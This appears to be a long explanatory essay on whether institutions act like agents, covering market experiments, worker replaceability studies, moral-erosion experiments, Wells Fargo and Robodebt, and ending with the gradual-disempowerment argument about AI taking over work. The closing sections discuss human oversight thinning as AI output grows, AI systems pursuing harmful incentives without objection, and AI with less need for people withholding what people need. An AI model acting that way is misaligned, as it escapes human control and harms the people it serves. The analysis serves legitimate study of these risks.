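On average, the four traders together gain $6.26, or 89 per cent of the maximum. The best trade usually comes first because the $10 buyer can bid high and the $3 seller can ask for little, so their offers are the most likely to meet. If the traders ignore their limits and all make offers between zero and $13, everyone eventually trades and the total gain is always $4, or 57 per cent of the maximum.

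The result also depends on who else is in the market. If the second buyer valued a crate at only $2 and the second seller had costs of $11, neither could trade with anyone, and the random traders would always gain the full $7. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) argue that a market's rules explain its efficiency, as long as people follow them.

Critics object that the limit on the programs isn't one of the market's rules. An exchange can check that a buyer has enough money, but it can't check what the apples are worth to the buyer and won't stop anyone from overpaying. Real traders have to impose the limit on themselves, and they don't always manage it. A study of classroom auctions in the conference programme *ZIMI2* (2021) compared human trading with several models. A model of traders who learn explained the efficiency of the auctions better than random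 bidding did, but random bidding explained the prices better. A mixture of 70 per cent learners and 30 per cent traders whose bids could lose them money explained both well.

Random traders can also trade at an average price far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, as Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough*. The size of the gap can be predicted from probability theory. Suppose ten sellers can each supply a crate for $4, and five buyers each value one at $10. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to about $4, which would give the buyers nearly all of the $6 gain from each trade. If buyers and sellers instead make random offers in pairs, as the four traders did, and split the difference whenever they trade, the average price is $7. Every buyer still gets a crate, so the market is perfectly efficient, but the sellers take half of the gains.

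In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman studied simulated markets in which everyone used simple zero-intelligence strategies. A program that learned by trial and error found ways to do better than the others. Traders in the auction are almost interchangeable as far as the total gain is concerned, but who they are still affects who gets the money, so each trader has a good reason to be skilful.

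A trader in these experiments also has to decide only what price to offer. The insurance company's head of claims decides which claims to fight, whom to hire and when to make an exception, so a random substitute would probably do much more damage.

### Three meanings of "replaceable"

People who call an institution's staff replaceable may mean that it can fill their posts, that it would produce as much with other people in them, or that it would still pursue the same ends. One of these can be true when another is false. Suppose an insurance company's head of claims resigns and the company finds a successor within a month. If the successor takes twice as long to settle each claim, the company has filled the post but its output has fallen. If the successor works just as fast but pays claims that the company used to fight, its output is the same but its ends have changed.

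The claim that an institution has a goal of its own depends mostly on whether it keeps the same direction when its staff change. Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process and the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway depend mostly on the same thing. But most of the evidence is about whether firms fill posts and how much they produce, because these are easier to measure.

### Filling a post

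Ordinary resignations are weak evidence of how replaceable workers are, because people often leave when a firm is already in trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, instead used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly. The workers were under 65 and had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. Jäger and colleagues matched each firm with one of the same size that had no such death, and compared the two over the following years.

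At the first annual count after the death, the firms had on average 0.34 fewer employees than the comparison firms. If they had done nothing to replace the dead worker, the shortfall would have been about 0.87 rather than one, because some workers in the comparison firms had also left by then. A year later the shortfall was 0.12, and after that it was too small to detect. The new employees were older and more experienced than the firms' usual recruits, and so more like the people who had died.

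But replacing people was expensive. The dead workers' colleagues earned about 0.7 per cent more the next year and became slightly more likely to stay. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good outsider at the going wage would have had no reason to pay its existing staff more. Using a model of how firms set wages, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of the worker's annual salary. In surveys, firms usually report spending about a month's pay on hiring and training. The higher estimates rely on the model, but they also include costs that the surveys miss, such as the loss of an experienced worker's skills and the pay rises that keep colleagues from leaving.

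If even the lowest of these estimates is about right, the clerk who disapproves of an unjust refusal has more power than we might expect of a replaceable worker, because replacing the clerk would cost the employer most of a year's salary. The employer therefore has some reason to tolerate a few delayed or missing files. But the study had no suitable data on the firms' revenue or productivity, so it couldn't establish whether the new workers did the job as well as the old ones.

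### Doing the same job equally well

Russian public procurement is a good test of whether different officials get the same results from the same rules. A federal law covers all purchases above about $35,000. When officials buy standard goods, such as boots or medicines, their only task beyond following the rules is to pay as little as possible. As far as is known, they all earn a flat salary. If officials were the cogs that Weber described, it would hardly matter which of them did the buying.

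*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examined 16 million purchases from 2011 to 2016. Schools, hospitals and ministries often changed the official who bought for them, and the study compared prices before and after about 65,000 of these changes. It ranked officials by the prices they had paid when buying for other organisations. An organisation that switched from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter paid 18 per cent less for the same kinds of goods. Prices fell as soon as the new official took over, and rose by a similar amount when an organisation switched the other way.

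Best and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the variation in prices to the officials and organisations involved, about half of that to each. This figure compares standard deviations. Comparing variances, which is more usual, gives a share of only about 15 per cent. The 18 per cent difference in prices is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on this choice.

The officials who paid less mostly did so by attracting more bidders. An official buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified one firm because its application didn't give the height of the soles and heels. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage got less than 10 per cent off the maximum price. Officials had to reject applications that didn't meet the specifications, but they had some choice about what to specify and how strictly to judge the applications.

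Although these officials made a large difference to what the government paid, the government could change what all of them were working towards by imposing a rule. For part of each year, the rule favoured certain Russian-made goods. If a supplier of foreign goods won an auction in which someone had offered a Russian product, the supplier received only 85 per cent of its bid. On average the policy moved purchases towards Russian manufacturers without raising prices. It saved about 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of officials carried it out, and less than 1 per cent when the most effective quarter did.

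Chief executives have more freedom than procurement officials, so they might matter more. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital records to study how chief executives' illnesses affected 12,753 Danish firms. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 5.8 per cent of its average level. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager was in hospital. Firms also invested less while their chief executives were ill. The effects were larger in family firms and in firms with no board.

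Bennedsen and colleagues checked whether bad results had made the executives ill, rather than illness harming the results. They found similar effects when they looked separately at illnesses that doctors don't link to stress, and found that firms weren't already doing badly before their chief executives went into hospital.

People who go into hospital usually miss far more work than the days they spend there, which helps explain how a ten-day stay can do so much damage. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for an average of 39 days that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

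The firms mostly didn't appoint anyone new while the chief executive was away, so the study shows that it matters whether someone is doing the job, but provides much less evidence about whether it matters who. Similarly, a room gets cold when the thermostat's battery runs out, even though any new battery of the same type would work just as well.

A chief executive's death is more informative, since somebody else has to take over. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth studied how stock markets react to such deaths. The reactions varied widely and predicted how the company's operating performance would change afterwards, so shareholders seem to have known which executives were doing well. Companies tended to gain value when an old chief executive died. Jenter and colleagues conclude that chief executives are important but that many reduce shareholder value.

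If shareholders are pleased when a chief executive dies, the directors have presumably kept that person on for too long. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a company pursues profit mechanically and replaces anyone who gets in the way.

### Changing the direction

Lower profits don't show that a firm's goal has changed, since a poor chief executive may be trying just as hard to make money as a good one. National leaders provide better evidence about goals, because some of them have changed what their governments were trying to do.

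Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which might have been a response to the state of the country. For each death, they compared the country's average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after.

Some of the dead leaders were good for growth and others were bad, so the average change was close to zero. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, or a variance of 36. The variance of a five-year average is 36/5 = 7.2, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 14.4 even if leaders make no difference. The actual changes around the deaths had a variance 31 per cent higher than this,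 an excess of about 4.5. Each change involves two leaders, so each leader accounts for about 2.25 of the excess. The standard deviation of leaders' effects on annual growth is the square root of this, about 1.5 percentage points.

On this estimate, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the country's income would be about 16 per cent higher than under an average leader. The calculation assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the date of each death five or six years earlier in their data, and the unusual changes in growth disappeared.

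The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate rose to 2.1 percentage points a year. The changes were especially clear in countries with no political parties or no legislature. When democratic leaders died, growth didn't change by more than usual.

Some governments' goals also changed after an autocrat died. Samora Machel established a one-party communist state in Mozambique and nationalised all private land. After he died in 1986, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party democracy and peace with the rebels. Growth averaged −7.7 per cent a year under Machel and 2.4 per cent afterwards. More generally, inflation changed by more than usual after autocrats died. The evidence for changes in government spending, taxes and trade policy was weaker.

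These results don't tell us much about any one leader. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few of the estimates were statistically significant. Growth varies so much from year to year that a good leader is hard to distinguish from a lucky one. Machel's successor, for example, might have benefited from changes in the wider world that he had no part in.

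At least two things could explain why democratic leaders seem more replaceable. Courts, parties and legislatures may stop them from changing much. Or voters and parties may choose successors who resemble the leaders they replace, in which case a leader's death would make little difference to growth even if leaders had a great deal of influence. Jones and Olken point out that their test can't detect the influence of leaders whose successors are very similar to them.

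Companies may also be stable because they choose similar people. To head its claims department, the insurance company promotes people who have spent years refusing claims, and its directors replace anyone who is too generous. One head of claims may then be much like the next, but this doesn't mean that the company would act the same way with anyone in the post. If the directors began to prefer generous candidates, the company could change quite quickly.

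People who follow detailed rules towards a goal that someone else has set, like the Russian procurement officials, seem easiest to replace without changing an institution's direction. Even they differ a good deal in how well they do the job. Autocrats with no party or legislature to restrain them seem hardest to replace without such a change. Middle managers and chief executives presumably fall in between, but the studies of firms measured employment, pay and profit, not how often a new person changes what a firm is trying to do.

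Interchangeable officials may even make the person at the top matter more, as in Weber's example of the occupied country. Jones and Olken found that leaders had no detectable effect on growth in the poorest countries, and they suggest that the state there may have been too weak for leaders to influence national outcomes. If so, a ruler who wants to change a country's direction needs many officials who will do what they are told.

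## How institutions get people to act against their own values

Some of the officials a ruler depends on will think their orders are wrong. An insurance company has the same problem with a clerk who thinks a refusal is unjust. The company can't physically make the clerk sign the refusal, so it has to arrange things in a way that gets the clerk to sign anyway.

Institutions can get people to act against their own values by paying them, choosing those who mind least, setting targets, and dividing the work so that nobody sees all of it. They also benefit when each person thinks somebody else would do the job anyway. Economists have studied several of these mechanisms in the laboratory, usually by offering people money to do harm.

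### Ten euros or a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which students in Bonn could either take €10 and let a mouse be gassed, or take nothing and save it. The choice was real, and the students learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46 per cent took the money.

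Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes how other participants traded. Each seller received a mouse and could bargain with a buyer over €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died and the buyer kept the rest of the money. This time 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did 76 per cent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

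But *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) points out that the people who chose alone chose only once, while the traders had ten rounds. A trader who accepted €10 or less in any round counted as willing. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of accepting in each round would accept at least once in 65 per cent of ten-round sessions.

Bartling and his co-authors therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants in Zurich could either take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

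| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **One person decides** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Two people bargain** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a much larger effect than bargaining, which made little difference. The method of counting explains only part of the effect of repetition. If we classify people by their typical price over the ten rounds instead of their lowest, about 57 per cent of each group were willing, still well above 41 per cent.

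Among those who decided ten times without bargaining, about 40 per cent named the same price every time. These people were no more willing to give up the donation than people who chose once. The rest kept to a higher standard in some rounds than in others. One possible reason is *moral licensing*, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse later, but the experiment didn't properly test this.

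A claims clerk decides hundreds of cases a year. If repetition weakens people's scruples, it could do so in a ministry as easily as in a firm, even if pay stays the same. But the Zurich sessions lasted about an hour and a half, so they are weak evidence about what happens over a career.

### When one willing person is enough

An institution can also produce a harmful result without changing many people's minds. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) put people in groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Each person chose between €10 and nothing, but if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6 per cent took it, compared with 46 per cent of those who chose alone, and every mouse in every group died.

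The rule accounts for nearly all of the extra deaths. If people in groups had behaved exactly as they did on their own, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 per cent, so the mice would almost certainly have died anyway.

An insurance company that needs only one person to sign is in a similar position, since it can offer the job to one candidate after another until someone accepts. It may not have to look for people with few scruples. Schneider, Brun and Weber found that morally questionable tasks came to pay more and that people sorted themselves between tasks accordingly, so the people who mind such tasks least presumably end up doing them.

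Falk and Szech explain the remaining rise, from 46 to 58.6 per cent, by what people believed about each other. In their model, a person takes the money if

*u* > *p* × *c*

where *u* is what the money is worth to them, *c* is the moral cost of causing the deaths, and *p* is the probability that their own choice decides the outcome. Suppose a student would need €30 to kill one mouse and €60 to kill eight. Alone, *p* is 1, so the student refuses €10. In a group, the student's choice matters only if the other seven all refuse. If each of them has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, *p* is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. The expected moral cost is then about €5, and the student takes the €10.

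The participants' guesses fit this account. Seventeen people in the groups expected nobody else to take the money, and only one of the seventeen took it. But about 18 per cent of those who thought they could not affect the outcome still refused. Falk and Szech suggest that these people were following a moral rule regardless of the consequences.

In a second experiment, participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who chose alone, 39.7 per cent took the €10, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups of eight. When group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1 per cent took it. After one member had taken the money, hardly anyone who chose later refused it.

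### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Economists call this argument the *replacement excuse*. It is often true, as it was in the groups of eight, but everyone in a group can believe it and together cause a harm that none of them feels responsible for.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, tested how much people are swayed by the excuse that someone else will make a trade if they don't. Five buyers and five sellers could make up to 15 trades between them, each of which cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The early trades were profitable, but the last ones left only €0.20 for the buyer and seller to share. When each person could make at most three trades, anyone who held back reduced the total, and 32 per cent tried to make the trades with tiny gains. When any trader could make all 15, others could easily replace a person who held back,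 and 83 per cent tried.

Two further tests suggest that the excuse is the cause. Traders became more active when the experimenters showed them that many people had traded in an earlier session. Groups of people with similar, moderate scruples also traded as much as other groups, so a few unusually selfish traders can't explain the result. Ziegler and his co-authors also found that, after allowing for repetition, markets eroded morals somewhat even when each person could trade only once, which is slightly less favourable to markets than the Zurich result.

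It is less clear when a social norm can stop people from using the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an early version of a paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people don't use this excuse if a norm classifies the selfish act as immoral, but are more inclined to act selfishly if there is no norm and someone else could step in. The 2023 version says more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

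The caution seems right, because most participants in the vaccine experiment expected others to call it inappropriate to take €1 instead of donating €1.50, and they traded anyway. In Zurich, 61 of 62 people expected others to condemn taking the 20 francs, yet about two-fifths of participants gave up the donation for half as much. The excuse may also weaken the norm. Danzer and Holzmann found that such excuses affect people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and how acceptable others find it.

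Outside the laboratory, people who excuse themselves by saying that someone else would do the job overlook the cost of finding a replacement, which was high in the German study of workers who died. A clerk who resigns over an unjust rule may not save any claims, but makes the rule more expensive to enforce.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Targets can get people to act against their values where pay alone may not, as at the American bank Wells Fargo. From 1998 the bank put more emphasis on selling existing customers extra products, such as savings accounts and debit cards. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), commissioned by the bank's independent directors, describes how the branch division set targets that rose almost every year. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

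The bank ranked branches and districts against each other, sometimes daily. Under one bonus plan, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day earned an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 earned $800. But when the directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on staff who had lost their jobs or resigned, they found that these employees blamed the pressure to meet targets much more often than the bonuses. That may have been partly self-serving, since it looks better to have acted under pressure than for money.

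Employees opened accounts without customers' permission, forged signatures, and moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones appear to be in use. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Senior managers seldom had to order any of this. Only nine of the 1,341 files contained an accusation that a district manager had explicitly directed misconduct, although junior staff often said that their branch managers had encouraged it.

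The false sales also led to higher targets. Suppose a branch's customers want 1,000 new products a year, and its target starts at 1,100 and rises by 10 per cent annually. To meet it, staff must sell 100 unwanted products in the first year, 210 in the second and 331 in the third. By the third year, the target has risen by 21 per cent, but the number of unwanted products has more than tripled.

The bank's own investigators saw the problem early. They counted 63 cases of staff manipulating sales in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank, one manager said in 2005 that the problem was "spiraling out of control". Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches.

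The dismissals came to about 1 per cent of the division's staff each year. In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, and the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, took this as good news because it suggested that nearly everyone else was honest. But the figure included only the people the bank had caught. Staff turnover was at least 30 per cent a year, and according to one witness, Tolstedt thought there would always be people willing to work in the branches.

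### Was it the bank or its managers?

The same conduct continued after the bank replaced thousands of branch employees, which is good evidence that the jobs were the problem more than the people in them. The conduct also changed with the targets. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. It passed 95 per cent by 2016, after the bank had eased the targets and begun to watch sales more closely.

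Blaming the bank therefore explains more than blaming dishonest tellers, but it explains less about why the targets lasted, because particular people set them and heard the objections. Tolstedt had warned Stumpf in 2004 that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". By 2012 several regional leaders were telling her that the targets were too high. When she learned that one of them, Lisa Stevens, had discussed the matter with the bank's chief risk officer, she told Stevens to stop. The directors thought Tolstedt had probably withheld information so that she could deal with the problem her own way, not to encourage misconduct. On her lawyers' advice, she declined to be interviewed.

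Lower-level managers mattered too. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, and Tolstedt held her up as a model. Managers in many other regions had similar targets but didn't copy her methods.

Tolstedt was also under pressure. The bank regularly told investors how many products its average household had, and a colleague wrote in 2012 that this figure had her "backed up against the wall". A successor would have faced the same pressure. But the directors' consultants later calculated that removing the empty and suspect accounts they could identify would have lowered the figure, which was about six, by at most 0.04. Prosecutors, who also considered products that customers had accepted but never used, called the effect on the figure substantial.

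The low-quality accounts cost the bank money, so the targets were a poor way to make a profit. A bank that single-mindedly maximised profit would have stopped opening such accounts. It seems more likely that a few executives trusted a method that had worked for years and were afraid to change it.

Outsiders ended the practice. The Los Angeles Times reported on it in 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million over as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. It dropped its product sales targets the same month. By then, senior leaders of the division had known of the misconduct for about 14 years. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

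The directors dismissed Tolstedt and four other senior executives, and took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay. They also concluded that managers had kept the board poorly informed, though a board that investigates its own company has a reason to blame the managers below it. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the directors had given too little attention to their own part.

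### Dividing the work

A person who would refuse to do a harmful thing may agree to do a small part of it. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Some participants may have doubted that the shocks were real, so the difference between the versions is probably more informative than either number.

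Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a harmful task among officials, software and the public. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The scheme compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't seem to match and the person couldn't explain why, the scheme often spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

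Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Averaged over the year, her $13,000 income comes to $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If benefits fall by 40 cents for each dollar earned, she receives a bill for $2,600 that she doesn't owe.

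Officials had previously checked many such cases with employers. The new scheme left recipients to find old payslips themselves, and at its height it started about as many reviews in a week as officials had once done in a year. Software calculated the debt, a letter gave the result, call-centre staff dealt with complaints and private collectors pursued the money, all without anybody having to decide that this particular woman owed $2,600.

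### Who knew about Robodebt, and who objected

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Early in 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet stated no change was necessary.

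Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading. In Holmes's view, Campbell kept quiet because she knew Morrison wanted the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging.

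Others did object. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the department's compliance checks, wrote to Campbell in early 2017 to warn that the department was charging people money they didn't owe. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted his rulings in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal, which would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version.

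The government ended the practice only after a court challenge. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged a debt on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the department cancelled it before a judge could rule. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. A later class action covered more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts that the government had claimed from over 400,000 people.

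These manoeuvres look like those of an agent protecting a goal. The department got around the lawyers, the tribunal and the first court case, and the scheme outlasted several changes of minister. But as with the San Francisco landlords, the ordinary motives of the people involved can explain each step. The budget already included the savings, and few officials wanted to tell a minister that the money wasn't there.

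Naming individuals explains more here than at Wells Fargo, because so much depended on a few people. If either Morrison or Campbell had told cabinet about the legal advice, ministers would have had to change the law openly or drop the plan. Treating the department as the actor better explains why a junior official's warning made so little difference. Taylor could see what was happening to individual people, but the officials who could have stopped the scheme mostly dealt with its savings and legal risk.

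### Refusal, strikes and courts

Unlike the parts of a machine, people in an institution can object to its purpose. They can refuse an order, tell outsiders about it, stop work together or testify in court. How well such resistance works depends partly on how many of them the institution needs.

Suppose that 46 per cent of people would do some harmful task for €10, as in Bonn. If the task needs only one willing person out of eight, it goes ahead 99.3 per cent of the time, but if the same eight must all agree, it goes ahead only 0.2 per cent of the time (0.46⁸). A rule that requires several independent signatures therefore lets a single refusal stop the task, provided that the institution can't replace whoever refuses.

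A strike has a similar effect. In 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, found that an engine waiting for repair came from the Chilean air force, whose jets had bombed the presidential palace in the previous year's coup. If only he had refused to work on it, a manager could have given the engine to a colleague. But the other workers refused too, and few people elsewhere had the skills to replace them. The engines stayed at the factory for about four years, until somebody took them away one night.

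Whistleblowing can work even when almost everyone else cooperates, because one person may be enough to inform a newspaper or a regulator. The articles about Wells Fargo relied on interviews with current and former employees. Whistleblowing is still risky. One manager at the bank lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud by two bankers, and he waited seven years before the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to rehire him and pay him about $5.4 million.

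Courts can also make obedience risky by holding people personally responsible and requiring them to testify, but only if somebody brings a case. Most people with a Robodebt bill had little money, and a lawyer would often have cost them more than the debt. The government could also end an awkward case by cancelling the debt, as it did with Masterton's. Amato's case succeeded partly because legal aid lawyers were prepared to try again.

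Officials who are free to refuse orders can use that freedom to harm people as well as protect them. A clerk who can block an unjust denial by losing the file can also lose the claim of somebody they dislike. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954, many officials in the South used delay and open defiance to keep their schools segregated for more than a decade.

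## What changes when AI systems fill the roles

Refusals, strikes and whistleblowing restrain an institution only while it needs the people involved. If robots could have repaired the Chilean jets' engines, Bob Fulton and his colleagues could not have kept the engines in Scotland for four years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they have needed people to function, and that people could lose their influence as AI takes over the work.

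Kulveit later made the argument more briefly in the blog post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People are now extremely useful to the economy and the state, and culture evolves through them. When human thinking stops being useful, we should expect the economy, the state and culture to become less aligned with us.

### How being useful has protected people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large social systems mostly produce results people want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by doing the work. An economy that runs on human labour gives companies and governments a reason to keep people fed, healthy and educated, even if nobody votes on it. The influence people have through their work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

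In the United States, payments for work make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Wages fund much of that spending, since most households live mainly on what they earn. If AI systems came to do half of the paid work and nothing replaced the lost wages, about 30 per cent of GDP would move from workers to the owners of the AI. The economy would then produce less of what the workers used to buy and more of what the owners want, such as data centres.

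This could happen without any fault in the market. In the Fisher market where Ann had $3 and Ben had $1, the crate of pears cost about $1.33, so Ben bought three-quarters of it with his dollar and Ann bought the rest, along with all the apples. If Ben loses his dollar, Ann gets all the fruit. The market still maximises its function, but it weights each buyer by their budget, so Ben's weight is now zero.

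States depend on people too. A government funded by income tax has a reason to want its citizens to earn well, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would have less reason to. Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and people can refuse orders that machines might carry out. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers mutinied rather than go on firing at crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days.

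Ideas that stop people from working or raising children tend to die out with their followers. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an idea no matter how badly it served the people who adopted it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect two things to make matters worse. Where an institution already rewards harmful conduct, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do. At Wells Fargo, for instance, some employees resigned or complained rather than open false accounts, whereas sales software might have opened them without objecting. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in others, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion in their favour. Kulveit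 and colleagues argue that the result could be a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Organisations that keep people in jobs that machines do better lose out to organisations that don't. This can happen even if the economy is not an agent and no AI system seeks power, so the argument is a version of the process reading. It is also close to Critch's production web, but it covers governments and culture as well as companies.

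The weakest step is probably the claim that how well institutions treat us depends mostly on how much they need us. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again, though pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens' labour less. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature, and oil revenue lets it manage without taxing its citizens' wages. Norway is also rich in oil, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil and remains one. The comparison suggests that good institutions can last at least half a century after a government comes to need its citizens' labour less, though Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil revenue.

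### How much of the work AI does now

AI companies have automated more of their own work than most employers have. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company added in September. Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

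OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of new models, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures mostly measure output. People at both companies still decide what to build, so AI has taken over a large part of many jobs but not the direction of the company. But people supervise the work less closely as output grows. Anthropic says that each of its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who once spent half an hour checking a colleague's daily work would now have about 40 seconds for the same amount of code, unless software did some of the checking. The automated companies Critch describes lost their human oversight in much the same way.

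### Would the owners stay in charge?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can keep adding copies until competition pushes wages down to the cost of running the machines. If wages stay high, governments can tax more than half of them and give the money to people.

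Competition does not obviously favour AI systems that own property. A person who lets an AI system invest freely on their behalf, and keeps the proceeds, is at no competitive disadvantage. Christiano made a similar point about automated companies that serve their shareholders.

Davidson also asks how the people at the top would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Honest AI systems would warn them that they were heading for disaster, and the group is small enough to make a deal. He therefore expects that, if AI does what its owners want, a small group would end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

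People outside the small group, such as a clerk with no shares and no job, would be no better off just because the new rulers were human. But human rule does change the problem, since a remedy for concentrated power would have to restrain particular people, who would presumably resist.

In an interview, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, answered the point about ownership with the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Davidson could reply that the aristocrats lacked a superhuman investment adviser, but good advice is of limited use to someone who has no savings or can't buy shares in the private companies where the new wealth appears.

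Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends loses their whole income if they lose their shares. If most people lived on dividends or government payments, their safety would depend on courts and officials who no longer needed anything from them.

Legal control can also become a formality. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. However, his predecessors gave up that power after a civil war, a revolution and many threats of further conflict. The example is therefore better evidence that rulers can lose power to determined rivals than that they can lose it without anybody noticing.

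### What people could bargain for

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the loss of dependence as a bargaining problem. It argues that an AI's gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as it stops depending on them. After that, the AI has a self-interested reason to let people have what they need only if it would lose more from a conflict with them than from doing so.

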